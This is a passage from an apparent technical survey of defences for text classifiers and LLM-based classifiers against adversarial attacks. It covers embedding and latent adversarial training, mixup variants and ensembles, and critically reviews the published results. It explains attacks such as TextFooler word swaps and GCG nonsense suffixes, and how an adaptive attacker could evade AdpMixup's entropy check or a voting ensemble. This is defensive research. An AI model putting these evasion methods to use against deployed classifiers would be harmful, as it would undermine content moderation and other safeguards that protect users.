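The limit usually applies to the whole text, which makes it tighter still. If a shift is spread evenly over the 44 words of an average AG News item (counting one token per word), each embedding can move by up to 0.15 under a limit of 1, and by up to 0.0015 under a limit of 0.01. A word-substitution attack instead leaves most embeddings unchanged and moves a few of them a long way.

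Conversely, *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out that a model can fail on shifted vectors yet withstand every real substitution, because the vectors that fool it may not correspond to any words. The attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, optimises an embedding to disrupt a language model. Replacing that embedding with the nearest real token often changes it so much that the attack stops working. Some of what a network learns from embedding-space training may therefore protect it against inputs that nobody can type.

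The Dirichlet method and ASCC avoid much of this problem by keeping the perturbed embedding between a word and its synonyms, but unlike a plain ball, they need a synonym list.

Training inside the ball could still help outside it. If the loss rises more slowly near the original text, it may also rise more slowly on the way to a synonym. Testing this requires attacks on real text.

### The dispute over text attacks

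Si and colleagues state in a footnote that gradient-based adversarial training is ineffective against text attacks, citing Li and Qiu's *TAVAT* (2020). TAVAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training) refines FreeLB. It stores the last shift for each word in the vocabulary and starts from it when that word next appears. It also allows larger shifts for tokens with larger gradients. Its main purpose is to improve performance on ordinary text, where it raised BERT's GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9. Li and Qiu even note that the shifts "do not need to represent words".

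Early evidence was not all negative. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), an attack that swaps synonyms became less effective after Miyato-style training. The TextDefender benchmark then tested several versions under equal conditions. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack:

| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
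|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 31.0 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |

These gains range from 6 to 19 points, and clean accuracy rose slightly in every case. The smallest gain, PGD's under TextFooler on AG News, could be due to the random seed, since Li and colleagues report only one figure per setting. The other gains are harder to attribute to chance, because all three methods improved on normal training under both attacks and on both datasets. The word "ineffective" is therefore too strong, though most of these models still mislabelled more than half the texts.

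### How far the shift may go

Li and colleagues suspected that the usual limit was too small. They retrained BERT on AG News with different limits and attacked each model:

| Limit ε | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
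| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

When the perturbation limit was raised from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8 to 45.2 per cent for PGD and from 30.5 to 45.8 per cent for FreeLB. Clean accuracy stayed within about half a point. A researcher who tested PGD only at 0.01 could reasonably conclude that it barely works.

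However, one of the PGD figures must be wrong. Li and colleagues report an accuracy under attack of 45.2 per cent and an attack success rate of 55.3 per cent. That success rate means the classifier still labelled correctly 44.7 per cent of the texts it had labelled correctly before the attack. For those to make up 45.2 per cent of all the texts, it would have had to label 101 per cent of them correctly at first. If the success rate is right, accuracy under attack was about 42.6 per cent, which is still nearly double the figure at the smallest limit, so the conclusion still holds.

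The larger limit did not always help. FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack was 43.6 per cent at the smallest limit and 42.5 per cent at the largest. How BERT-Attack chooses words doesn't obviously explain this, since PGD gained 14 points under the same attack.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), however, found that training BERT film-review classifiers on altered texts made them more robust than training on shifted embeddings, which gave better accuracy on new, unaltered text. Both of the embedding methods tested clip the shift to a fixed limit, and Altinisik and colleagues present them as basic versions that improved variants should beat. The result is therefore weak evidence about training with a much larger limit.

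### FreeLB++ and the number of steps

The last two rows of the table of limits are identical because a limit of 1 never came into play. Each step adds at most α to the length of the shift. Leaving aside the small random start, this means that

‖δ‖ after K steps ≤ K · α

When ε is larger than K · α, projection has no effect, and the number of steps limits how far the search can go. In the invented example, where α is 0.3, three steps can cover at most 0.9, so they cannot reach "spotless" at a distance of 4. Reaching it takes at least fourteen steps, which can cover up to 4.2.

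Li and colleagues propose FreeLB++, which removes the projection from FreeLB and uses more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). Under TextFooler, it kept 51.5 per cent accuracy on AG News and 45.3 per cent on IMDB, compared with 31.6 and 29.4 per cent for FreeLB. Its clean accuracy was 95.1 and 93.2 per cent, slightly above normal training. It also beat the benchmark's other defences under this attack, though that ranking needs separate scrutiny. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy rose from 21.7 to 39.9 per cent on IMDB but fell from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent on AG News.

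More steps help only up to a point. On AG News, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that with too few steps the network trains on too small a region around each text, while with too many the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the original. In the example, enough steps could move "perfect" past "spotless" and near words of criticism, and the program would still label the result positive.

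FreeLB++ may tolerate more steps than PGD because it averages over the whole path. With 30 steps, the most distant point contributes one thirtieth of the update, whereas in PGD training the final point contributes all of the adversarial part.

Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods, so choosing the number of steps by clean accuracy will give too few and underrate the defence. A better method is to train with several settings, such as 3, 10 and 30 steps, and compare the resulting models under a small text attack on validation texts. The final test should use different texts and at least one different attack. The report should give the perturbation limit, the step length, the number of steps and whether the limit applies to each token or the whole text. "We used FreeLB with ε = 1" is not enough to reproduce the result, because the step length and number of steps may have restricted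 the perturbation more than ε did.

The extra steps also slow training, since 30 steps need about 30 forward and backward passes per batch. The method is therefore "free" only compared with PGD at the same number of steps. On IMDB, FreeLB++ should take about ten times as long as normal training, which is still much less time than Ivgi and Berant needed to regenerate TextFooler examples at every step.

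The benchmark also predates the confidence correction that Raina and colleagues recommend, so a new test of FreeLB++ should apply it first.

### Fast-gradient training of toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested single-step adversarial training, which they call FGM (fast gradient method), on toxicity detectors. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of statements that GPT-3 generated about minority groups.

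Their attack has full access to the model. It shifts a text's embeddings over several steps to increase the loss, then replaces them with nearby real tokens, using BERT to propose substitutes. They ran it on 7,400 texts per classifier and kept those whose label it changed. They then retrained the classifiers in two ways for ten epochs, with FGM at ε = 1 or with adversarial examples mixed into the training data, one for every three clean texts. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each model labelled correctly:

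| Classifier | Undefended | FGM | Adversarial examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0 | 42.7 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0 | 38.7 | 58.9 |

FGM stayed below 40 per cent on ToxiGen but not on Jigsaw. It slightly raised clean accuracy for all four classifiers. Adding adversarial examples did better in three of the four cases, but on Jigsaw it reduced clean accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa.

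The FGM figures come from the epoch with the best adversarial accuracy, which varied greatly between epochs on Jigsaw. BERT's adversarial accuracy was 42.7 per cent after the third epoch and 10.9 per cent after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0 to 12.4 per cent after its first epoch. Clean accuracy was a poor indicator of the collapse, during which BERT's fell by only 0.3 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to a single attention head, one of the 144 components through which these networks combine information from different tokens. They argue that FGM's shifts mostly act through this head, so training makes the classifier rely on it too heavily. The explanation fits the more stable results on ToxiGen, where no single head dominates, but they did not test it by training without the head.

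These appear to be static results. The undefended models score about zero because the test consists of texts that had already fooled them, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe no fresh attack on the retrained models. When Si and colleagues ran static tests on BERT, retraining with a new seed alone added about 40 points or more under TextFooler. The attacks and datasets differ, but retraining alone could plausibly explain gains of 35 to 43 points. The experiment shows that FGM training can be unstable, but it is weak evidence about how well such training resists a new attack.

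### Shifting the hidden layers of language models

Text-level adversarial training is even slower for classifiers built on large language models, because every query runs through billions of parameters. Two related methods avoid the text search. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) applies PGD to the token embeddings, as above. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden vectors after the first few layers of the network. Its objective is the same, with the vectors at the chosen layer in place of X.

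*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three language models, each turned into a classifier by adding a final layer that outputs a label. The main dataset was IMDB film reviews. The attacks append ten tokens, usually nonsense, to each review rather than swapping words. One of them, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses gradients to choose promising tokens, tries 128 replacements per round and keeps the best. The text-level baseline was R2D2, which trains on a regularly refreshed pool of GCG examples.

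The table gives GCG's success rate on each model, with the computation per training step, in trillions of operations, in brackets:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| R2D2 | 58 (3,750) | 35 (331) | 19 (162) |
| CAT | 8 (185) | 35 (76) | 19 (32) |
| LAT | 2 (167) | 10 (66) | 14 (29) |
| Cheaper LAT | 15 (140) | 26 (39) | 33 (20) |

LAT gave the lowest success rate on all three models and used between a fifth and a twentieth of R2D2's computation. This does not show that hidden layers are a better place for the shifts than embeddings, because He and colleagues updated every parameter in LAT but only small added components in CAT. They also confined LAT's shifts to the last 20 tokens, where the attack would place its suffix.

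The last row is their own method, which freezes the language model and trains only a small correction to the hidden vectors, with at most 0.02 per cent as many parameters as the model. It also computes the shifts on a copy of the network with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain layers. Together these changes cut computation by an average of 29.6 per cent compared with standard LAT, which already needed much less computation than text-level training. However, GCG succeeded more often on all three models than it did with standard LAT.

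The reduced copy has to stay close to the original. On Pythia, removing a quarter of those neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26 to 33 per cent, and removing half raised it to 89 per cent. Applying the correction to only the last token left a success rate of 61 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the last 20 tokens. The attack's other tokens could still influence the last one through the later layers.

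He et al. attacked only 100 texts per model, too few for differences of a few points to mean much. They also ran GCG for only ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker might do better (see the later tests of attack effort).

The gap between vectors and words also appeared on another dataset, PasswordMatch. Its inputs are artificial and only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix is a very large change. GCG succeeded against an undefended Pythia classifier 92 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent after LAT, 52 per cent after the version that needs less compute, and 4 per cent after R2D2, which had trained on real suffixes. On Enron emails, a spam-filtering task with longer texts, LAT reduced the success rate from 96 to 29 per cent and R2D2 reduced it to 11 per cent.

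Some newer methods combine shifted embedding vectors with attacks made of real tokens during training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes one of them, MixAT.

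## Mixup: training on blended examples

Mixup shifts a text's embedding vectors towards those of another training text and changes the label in proportion. Embedding-space adversarial training instead shifts the vectors in the direction that raises the loss most, without changing the label. Mixup needs no attack program, synonym list or search for a worst case, so it adds little to the training time.

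Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the method for images. The program picks two training examples at random and computes

blended input = λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_j

blended label = λ · y_i + (1 − λ) · y_j

Here x_i and x_j are the two input vectors, and y_i and y_j are their labels, each written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mixing weight λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1.

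In the earlier two-dimensional example, "perfect" is at (1, 1). Put "dreadful" at (−9, 1) and let λ be 0.7:

0.7·(1, 1) + 0.3·(−9, 1) = (−2, 1)

0.7·(1, 0) + 0.3·(0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

The new training point is (−2, 1), and its label is 70 per cent positive and 30 per cent negative. The loss for this point is

−0.7 · log p(positive) − 0.3 · log p(negative)

which is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier gives the positive label a probability of exactly 0.7. A probability of 0.99 would cost 1.39. Mixup therefore penalises the classifier for being almost certain about points that lie between two classes.

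The program draws the weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution, Beta(α, α). With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the weights fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most blends closely resemble one of the two originals. With α = 8, most weights fall between 0.3 and 0.7. As α approaches zero, mixup approaches normal training. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.4, and larger values made the network fit the data too loosely. Blending only images of the same class did not bring the same gains.

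### Where to blend a text

Mixup can blend two images directly because they are grids of numbers, but no word is 70 per cent "perfect" and 30 per cent "dreadful". Text methods therefore blend vectors that represent the text, such as embeddings. Most leave the result as vectors and differ in where they do the blending, though *inversedMixup* (2026) describes a way to turn blended embeddings back into sentences.

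The earliest place texts were blended was the input, where Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, padded the shorter text with zeros and blended the embeddings position by position. If "Perfect performance by the actor" is blended with "A dreadful film", "perfect" blends with "a" and "performance" with "dreadful". The last two words of the longer text blend with zeros, which only shortens their vectors. The paper's second version blends one vector per sentence, just before the final layer.

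Guo and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Blending embeddings raised an LSTM's accuracy from 86.5 to 90.5 per cent on a task of sorting questions into six types. On SST-2, a convolutional network gained at most 0.7 points from mixup, and it lost almost 3 when its embeddings were random and frozen.

TMix, introduced in *MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020), blends texts further inside the network. The lower layers of BERT process the two texts separately. At one layer, TMix blends their hidden vectors at every token position, and the upper layers process only the result. For each batch, it picks the blending layer at random from layers 7, 9 and 12 of BERT's 12, because earlier research had found that these layers carry information about both grammar and meaning. Chen and colleagues also replace λ with 1 − λ whenever λ is below 0.5, so the first text always gets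 at least half the weight. They designed TMix for training with few labelled texts, not for defence.

SMix, which Si and colleagues tested alongside TMix, blends only one vector per text, the hidden vector of the special token that BERT places at the start. This vector represents the whole text. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes several more variants, including one that uses a separate weight for every dimension of every word. A results table that lists only "mixup" doesn't show which variant was used, so the paper should also state where the blending happens, the layers and α.

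### Why blending may help, and where it may not

Normal training constrains the classifier only at the training examples. Between them, its probabilities can jump, and a small shift in the input may be enough to cross the decision boundary. Mixup trains the classifier to change its prediction gradually along the line from one example to another. For example, the positive probability should be 0.7 at a point three-tenths of the way from "perfect" to "dreadful", and 0.5 halfway. Zhang and colleagues found that image networks trained this way had smaller gradients between training examples, so small shifts there changed the output less.

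Mixup is related to adversarial training. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) proved in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* that mixup has the same expected loss as a method that moves one example towards another but keeps the first one's label. Unlike projected gradient descent, which moves an example in the direction that most increases the loss, mixup moves it towards a randomly drawn example.

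An attacker can choose other directions. The line from "perfect" to "dreadful" runs left from (1, 1), but "spotless" is to the right, at (5, 1), so no blend of "perfect" and "dreadful" comes near it. Other pairs of training texts give other lines, but a blend at the input moves nearly all of a text's embeddings at once, while a word swap moves one of them far and leaves the rest unchanged. *MixupE* (2022) adds that mixup can even make a network more sensitive around some examples, and that the conditions for this arose early in the training of two image networks.

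Mixup works best against weak attacks, according to both theory and image experiments. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) proves that mixup reduces an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which explains robustness to attacks that take a single gradient step. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers in one step, mixup cut the error rate from 90.7 to 75.2 per cent. When the attack took ten steps, the error rate was 99.9 per cent without mixup and 99.6 with it. When they built the ten-step examples against a different network, the error rate was 57.3 per cent without mixup and 40.9 with it. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends hidden layers much as TMix does, likewise reports a large gain against a one-step attack and no significant gain against projected gradient descent.

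TextFooler and PWWS also adjust their edits over many steps using the model's responses, so these results suggest that mixup will do little to protect text classifiers. The results may not carry over to text, though, because a text attacker can use only real words.

### Mixup under text attacks

Si and colleagues tested TMix and SMix alone and in combination with adversarial data augmentation. They attacked every model afresh. The table shows accuracy under attack, where "attack texts" means training on texts from the same attack:

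| Model, dataset and attack | No defence | TMix | SMix | Attack texts | Attack texts and TMix | Attack texts and SMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 14.8 | 21.2 | 22.5 | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 24.2 | 43.2 | 32.0 | 25.8 | 51.0 | 60.9 |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
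| RoBERTa, SST-2, PWWS | 28.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 25.3 | 36.7 | 41.9 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, TextFooler | 5.4 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | 28.1 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 50.4 | 55.1 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 6.4 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 12.5 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa, AG News, PWWS | 47.5 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| RoBERTa, AG News, TextFooler | 25.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 44.6 | 56.3 | 51.3 |

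Mixup alone helped RoBERTa on IMDB, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 6.4 per cent to between 21 and 22. The random seed is unlikely to explain this gain, since three other undefended versions of the model scored between 1.8 and 3.5 per cent. But BERT gained only about 1 point there under the same attack with SMix, and its accuracy fell to zero with TMix. On AG News, mixup alone made almost no difference under TextFooler and slightly lowered accuracy under PWWS.

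Most of the SST-2 gains could be due to chance. RoBERTa scored from 25.5 to 32.1 per cent under PWWS when only the random seed changed, and both mixup scores fall inside that range. Si and colleagues' table supports the claim that mixup helps on long film reviews, against PWWS for both models and against TextFooler for one of them. This is narrower than their conclusion that mixup alone can often improve robustness.

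These tests may hide some of mixup's benefit because they did not cap how many words the attacker could change. On IMDB, TextFooler replaced 10.2 per cent of the words on average to fool undefended BERT and 12.1 per cent to fool BERT trained with TMix. Under TextDefender's 10 per cent cap, some of those attacks would have failed. But mixup also changes how confident a classifier is, and these tests predate the confidence correction, so part of the gain could come from confidence scores that mislead the attacker.

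### Adding attack texts to the mixture

The combined method is called AMDA (adversarial and mixup data augmentation), or MixADA in some of the paper's figures and in its code. It adds attack texts to the training set, as in adversarial data augmentation, then trains a new model simultaneously on the enlarged set and on blends of random pairs from it.

The total loss has two parts:

total loss = ordinary loss on original and edited texts + mixup loss on blended pairs

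The mixup loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the blended label and is zero when they match.

A pair may consist of two originals, two edited texts or one of each. If the "perfect" review is paired with its own "spotless" version and the original has a weight of 0.7, the blended word lies at 0.7·(1, 1) + 0.3·(5, 1) = (2.2, 1). The label stays fully positive because both texts are positive. The classifier now trains on a point on the line between the original word and the attacker's replacement. Because pairs are random, a text is seldom paired with its own edited copy, but every edited text is used in many blends.

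The better version of AMDA outperformed both attack texts alone and mixup alone in all ten comparisons. For RoBERTa on IMDB, it raised accuracy under TextFooler by 45.5 points to 51.8 per cent, whereas attack texts alone added about 6 points and TMix alone about 15. On AG News, most of the gain came from the attack texts. Under PWWS, training with these alone gave 67.0 per cent accuracy, and blending added at most 3 points. AMDA did better with SMix than with TMix in seven of the ten comparisons, with no obvious pattern.

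AMDA also lowered clean accuracy by no more than 1.6 points in any of these tests. Si and colleagues suggest that blended examples lie closer to the original data than attack texts do. Mixup may also reduce the effect of edits that changed a text's meaning. When Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 20 per cent of their training images, the final test error was 16.6 per cent with normal training and 6.4 per cent with mixup. However, bad edits are less random than those labels, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to them.

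The 51.8 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Each model had trained on texts from the same attack that later tested it, so the figures don't measure robustness to a held-out attack. The attacks could also change any number of words. PWWS replaced 37.5 per cent of the words in an average IMDB review to fool undefended RoBERTa, and 59.7 per cent to fool RoBERTa trained with AMDA and TMix. The attacker did have to change more words, which Si and colleagues count as further evidence of robustness, but a review with more than half its words replaced may well have lost its original sentiment. Other researchers have not always found gains this large, which is one of the disagreements between published rankings.

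Anyone running AMDA has to choose α and the number of attack texts, and the paper offers no reliable defaults:

- **Attack texts.** The researchers attacked 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the SST-2 training texts, and 5 to 20 per cent of the much longer IMDB reviews. Attacking more texts did not consistently make the model more robust.
- **Mixing parameter.** They tried α at 0.2, 0.4, 2, 4 and 8. The best value differed between datasets.

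They tuned the number of attack texts first and then α. A fair comparison needs every baseline to be tuned in the same way, using a small attack on validation texts. They generated all the attack texts once, before training, and got much worse results when they regenerated the texts at each epoch.

### AdpMixup: blending modules instead of examples

With AMDA, a developer has to retrain a classifier to protect it against a new attack. *Adapters Mixup* (Nguyen and Le, 2024) introduces AdpMixup, a method that avoids this by blending parts of models called adapters. These are small modules that a developer inserts into a pre-trained network and trains while the rest of the network stays frozen. An adapter can have as little as 0.1 per cent of the network's parameters.

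The defender trains one adapter on clean texts and another on attack texts. When a text arrives, the program blends their parameters:

parameters in use = frozen network + β · clean adapter + (1 − β) · attack adapter

The weight β (beta) is different for each text and depends on how uncertain the two adapters are about it. For the clean adapter, the program computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities and converts it to a score:

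score = (highest entropy − entropy of this text) / (highest entropy − lowest entropy)

The highest and lowest entropy values come from 100 clean training texts. Suppose they are 0.69 and 0.01. If the clean adapter gives one label a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06 and the score is 0.93, so the text looks clean. If the probability is only 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 and the score is 0.03, so the text looks attacked. The program averages this score with a similar one from the attack adapter to get β. If several attacks are known, it trains an adapter for each and averages the resulting mixtures.

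This relies on the clean adapter making low-confidence predictions on adversarial examples. It often does, because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips. But the sentiment classifier at the start gave the "spotless" review an almost 100 per cent probability of being negative, so its entropy would be close to zero and the program would treat the text as clean. An attacker who knew the defence could keep editing until the wrong label had an equally high probability.

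Nguyen and Le tested BERT and RoBERTa on five datasets with four word-level and two character-level attacks. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy when the defender knew the attack:

| Method | Word-level, clean texts | Word-level, attacked texts | Character-level, clean texts | Character-level, attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 91.7 | 49.7 | 91.7 | 59.3 |
| One model trained on both | 89.8 | 65.6 | 89.2 | 71.6 |
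| Two whole models averaged | 77.1 | 59.8 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Two adapters averaged equally | 90.6 | 66.7 | 90.4 | 72.9 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 76.6 |

AdpMixup kept almost all the clean accuracy. On attacked texts, it beat ordinary training on a mix of clean and attacked texts by about 5 points. Averaging two complete networks worked badly, probably because their parameters had drifted too far apart. Adapters share a frozen network, which keeps the two versions close. Choosing the mixing weight β separately for each text added 4 to 5 points over an equal average for RoBERTa, but only 1 to 2 for BERT.

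AdpMixup mostly kept its advantage over a single model trained on both kinds of text when the attacks were unfamiliar. With only character-level attacks known in advance, RoBERTa with AdpMixup scored 61.6 per cent on TextFooler's examples, compared with 56.2 for the single model, but the single model scored a point higher on PWWS examples. As the number of known word-level attacks rose from one to three, AdpMixup's accuracy on examples from other word-level attacks rose from 65.7 to 69.1 per cent, and its clean accuracy was 91.6 per cent in both cases. The single model's accuracy on attacked texts also rose, from 60.4 to 64.0 per cent, but its clean accuracy fell from 89.9 to 86.1.

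Nguyen and Le appear to have scored the methods on fixed, prepared sets of adversarial examples, so the figures probably overstate how well AdpMixup would hold up against an attacker who can query it. They also ran TextFooler with an unusually strict minimum word similarity of 0.85.

They compared AdpMixup with AMDA in one small test, apparently on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. Both had trained on TextFooler's examples. On new TextFooler examples, AdpMixup scored 68.6 per cent and AMDA 68.3. On examples from particle swarm optimisation, an attack neither had trained on, the scores were 64.2 and 62.5. MRPC has 408 test pairs, so if they used all of them, AdpMixup's lead there is seven pairs. The stronger argument for AdpMixup is convenience, since a defender can respond to a new attack by training one more adapter.

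That convenience slows down classification, because the program must run an adapter for every known attack. Nguyen and Le suggest running the full set only when β falls below 0.4. In their trial, where 15 per cent of the texts were adversarial, this shortcut missed a quarter of the adversarial texts and lowered overall accuracy from 88.3 to 85.6 per cent.

*Mixup Model Merge* (2025) blends whole language models in a random ratio. For a language model merged with a mathematics model, random blending reduced the relative loss of performance under the DeepWordBug attack from 5.0 to 1.1 per cent on CoLA but increased it from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent on SST-2.

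## Ensembles and randomised predictions

An ensemble classifies a text with several separate models and combines their predictions. Its members can be different networks, or one network that classifies several altered copies of the same text. AdpMixup instead merges several adapters into one set of parameters before it classifies a text.

### Averaging and voting

There are two common ways to combine K members. Averaging takes the mean of their logits:

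combined logits = (z_1 + … + z_K) / K

Some ensembles average the probabilities instead. Majority voting counts labels and ignores how confident each member is:

score of a label = (number of members that predict it) / K

Averaging and voting can produce different labels. Suppose three members classify the "spotless" review, and the differences between their positive and negative logits are 0.6, 0.4 and −4.0. The average is −1.0, so averaging labels the review negative, but voting labels it positive by two to one. With averaging, an attacker can sometimes change the ensemble's label by making one member's score very wrong. Voting prevents this, but it discards the scores that an attack such as TextFooler uses to choose its next edit, which makes voting ensembles hard to test fairly.

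### Members that fail together

Suppose that an attacked text fools each of three members 40 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, a majority fails with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

so voting reduces the failure rate only from 40 to 35.2 per cent. If the members always fail on the same texts, the rate stays at 40 per cent. And if each member fails 80 per cent of the time, three independent members do worse than one, because the majority fails 89.6 per cent of the time. Voting helps only when the members are usually right.

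Even this calculation overstates the ensemble's robustness, because an attacker can target the combined output. TextFooler needs only a label and a score, so it can treat the ensemble as a single victim model and keep whichever edits lower the combined score. In a hypothetical ensemble of three members, where each candidate edit has an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling each member, one edit fools a majority only 2.8 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can try 100 such edits will find at least one that works about 94 per cent of the time. When Le and colleagues attacked an ensemble of five recurrent networks, it was no more accurate on average than a single network.

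Jin and colleagues measured how often the weaknesses of different architectures coincide. They collected the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool one network and gave them to two others. The table shows the second network's accuracy on those reviews, so a high figure means that few of the attacks transferred:

| Network first fooled | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | – | 84.9 | 90.2 |
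| LSTM | 74.9 | – | 87.9 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 85.1 | – |

The 84.9 and 90.2 per cent are the second network's accuracy on reviews that had fooled the first. Chai and colleagues quote them as attack success rates, which would mean that almost every attack transferred. BERT mislabelled only 9.8 per cent of the reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, compared with 9.1 per cent of unaltered reviews. Transfer was much more common on SNLI, the sentence-pair task, where the second network's accuracy ranged from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent.

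*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) defines the transfer rate as the share of successful attacks on one model that also fool another, counting only inputs that both models labelled correctly before the attack. This is a cleaner measure because it excludes inputs that the second model would have got wrong anyway.

Low transfer protects an ensemble against an attacker who can't query it and has to work on a substitute. It is much weaker evidence of robustness to a direct attack, which keeps searching until the ensemble's combined label changes. Si and colleagues' static tests showed that old examples often fail even on a retrained copy of the same model, while a fresh attack succeeds.

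### Training the members to differ

Ensemble members trained separately on the same data may learn similar weaknesses. Two methods from image recognition train all the members together and penalise them for being too alike. Le and colleagues used both methods as baselines for text.

#### Diversity Training

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) compares the gradients of an ensemble's members. If two members' gradients point the same way, one small change to the input will harm both.

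In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose one member's gradient at "perfect" is (0.3, −0.4). If a second member's gradient is (0.6, −0.8), the cosine similarity between them is 1, so a small shift along the first member's gradient raises both members' losses. If the second member's gradient is (0.4, 0.3) instead, the similarity is 0, and the same shift leaves its loss almost unchanged.

The training penalty combines the similarities of all pairs of members:

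penalty = log(sum over all pairs of exp(cosine similarity of their gradients))

total loss = average loss of the members + λ · penalty

The exponential makes the most similar pair count the most. A larger λ forces the gradients further apart but costs more clean accuracy.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ensembles of five image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker built adversarial examples on a separate ensemble and never queried the target. With one architecture, Diversity Training raised the ensemble's lowest accuracy across five attacks from 8.6 to 50.0 per cent. When the attacker could change each pixel three times as much, the lowest accuracy rose only from 3.2 to 11.7 per cent. Diversity Training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9 to 84.0 per cent.

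This method will probably work less well on text, for two reasons. First, the experiment measured only transferred attacks, whereas TextFooler queries the ensemble itself. Second, two members with perpendicular gradients at "perfect" may still both fail when "spotless" replaces it, because a word swap is too large a change for gradients to predict its effect reliably.

Le and colleagues describe the added term as maximising the "coherency" of the members' gradients, but the method minimises it, so anyone implementing the baseline should work from its original paper.

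#### Adaptive Diversity Promoting

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) let the members agree on the right class but train them to give different probabilities to the wrong ones. Suppose two members each give a sports item from AG News a 0.7 probability of being "sports". If one gives the remaining 0.3 to "world" and the other gives it to "business", an edit that makes the first choose "world" is less likely to make the second do the same.

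To measure this, the method takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescales them to a vector of length 1, and makes these vectors the columns of a table M. The diversity score is

diversity = det(MᵀM)

where det is the determinant. For two members this equals 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity between their vectors. It is 1 in the example above, and would be 0 if both members favoured "world". The training program then minimises

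total loss = sum of the members' losses − α · entropy of the average prediction − β · log(diversity)

The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution gives the right class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to diversify.

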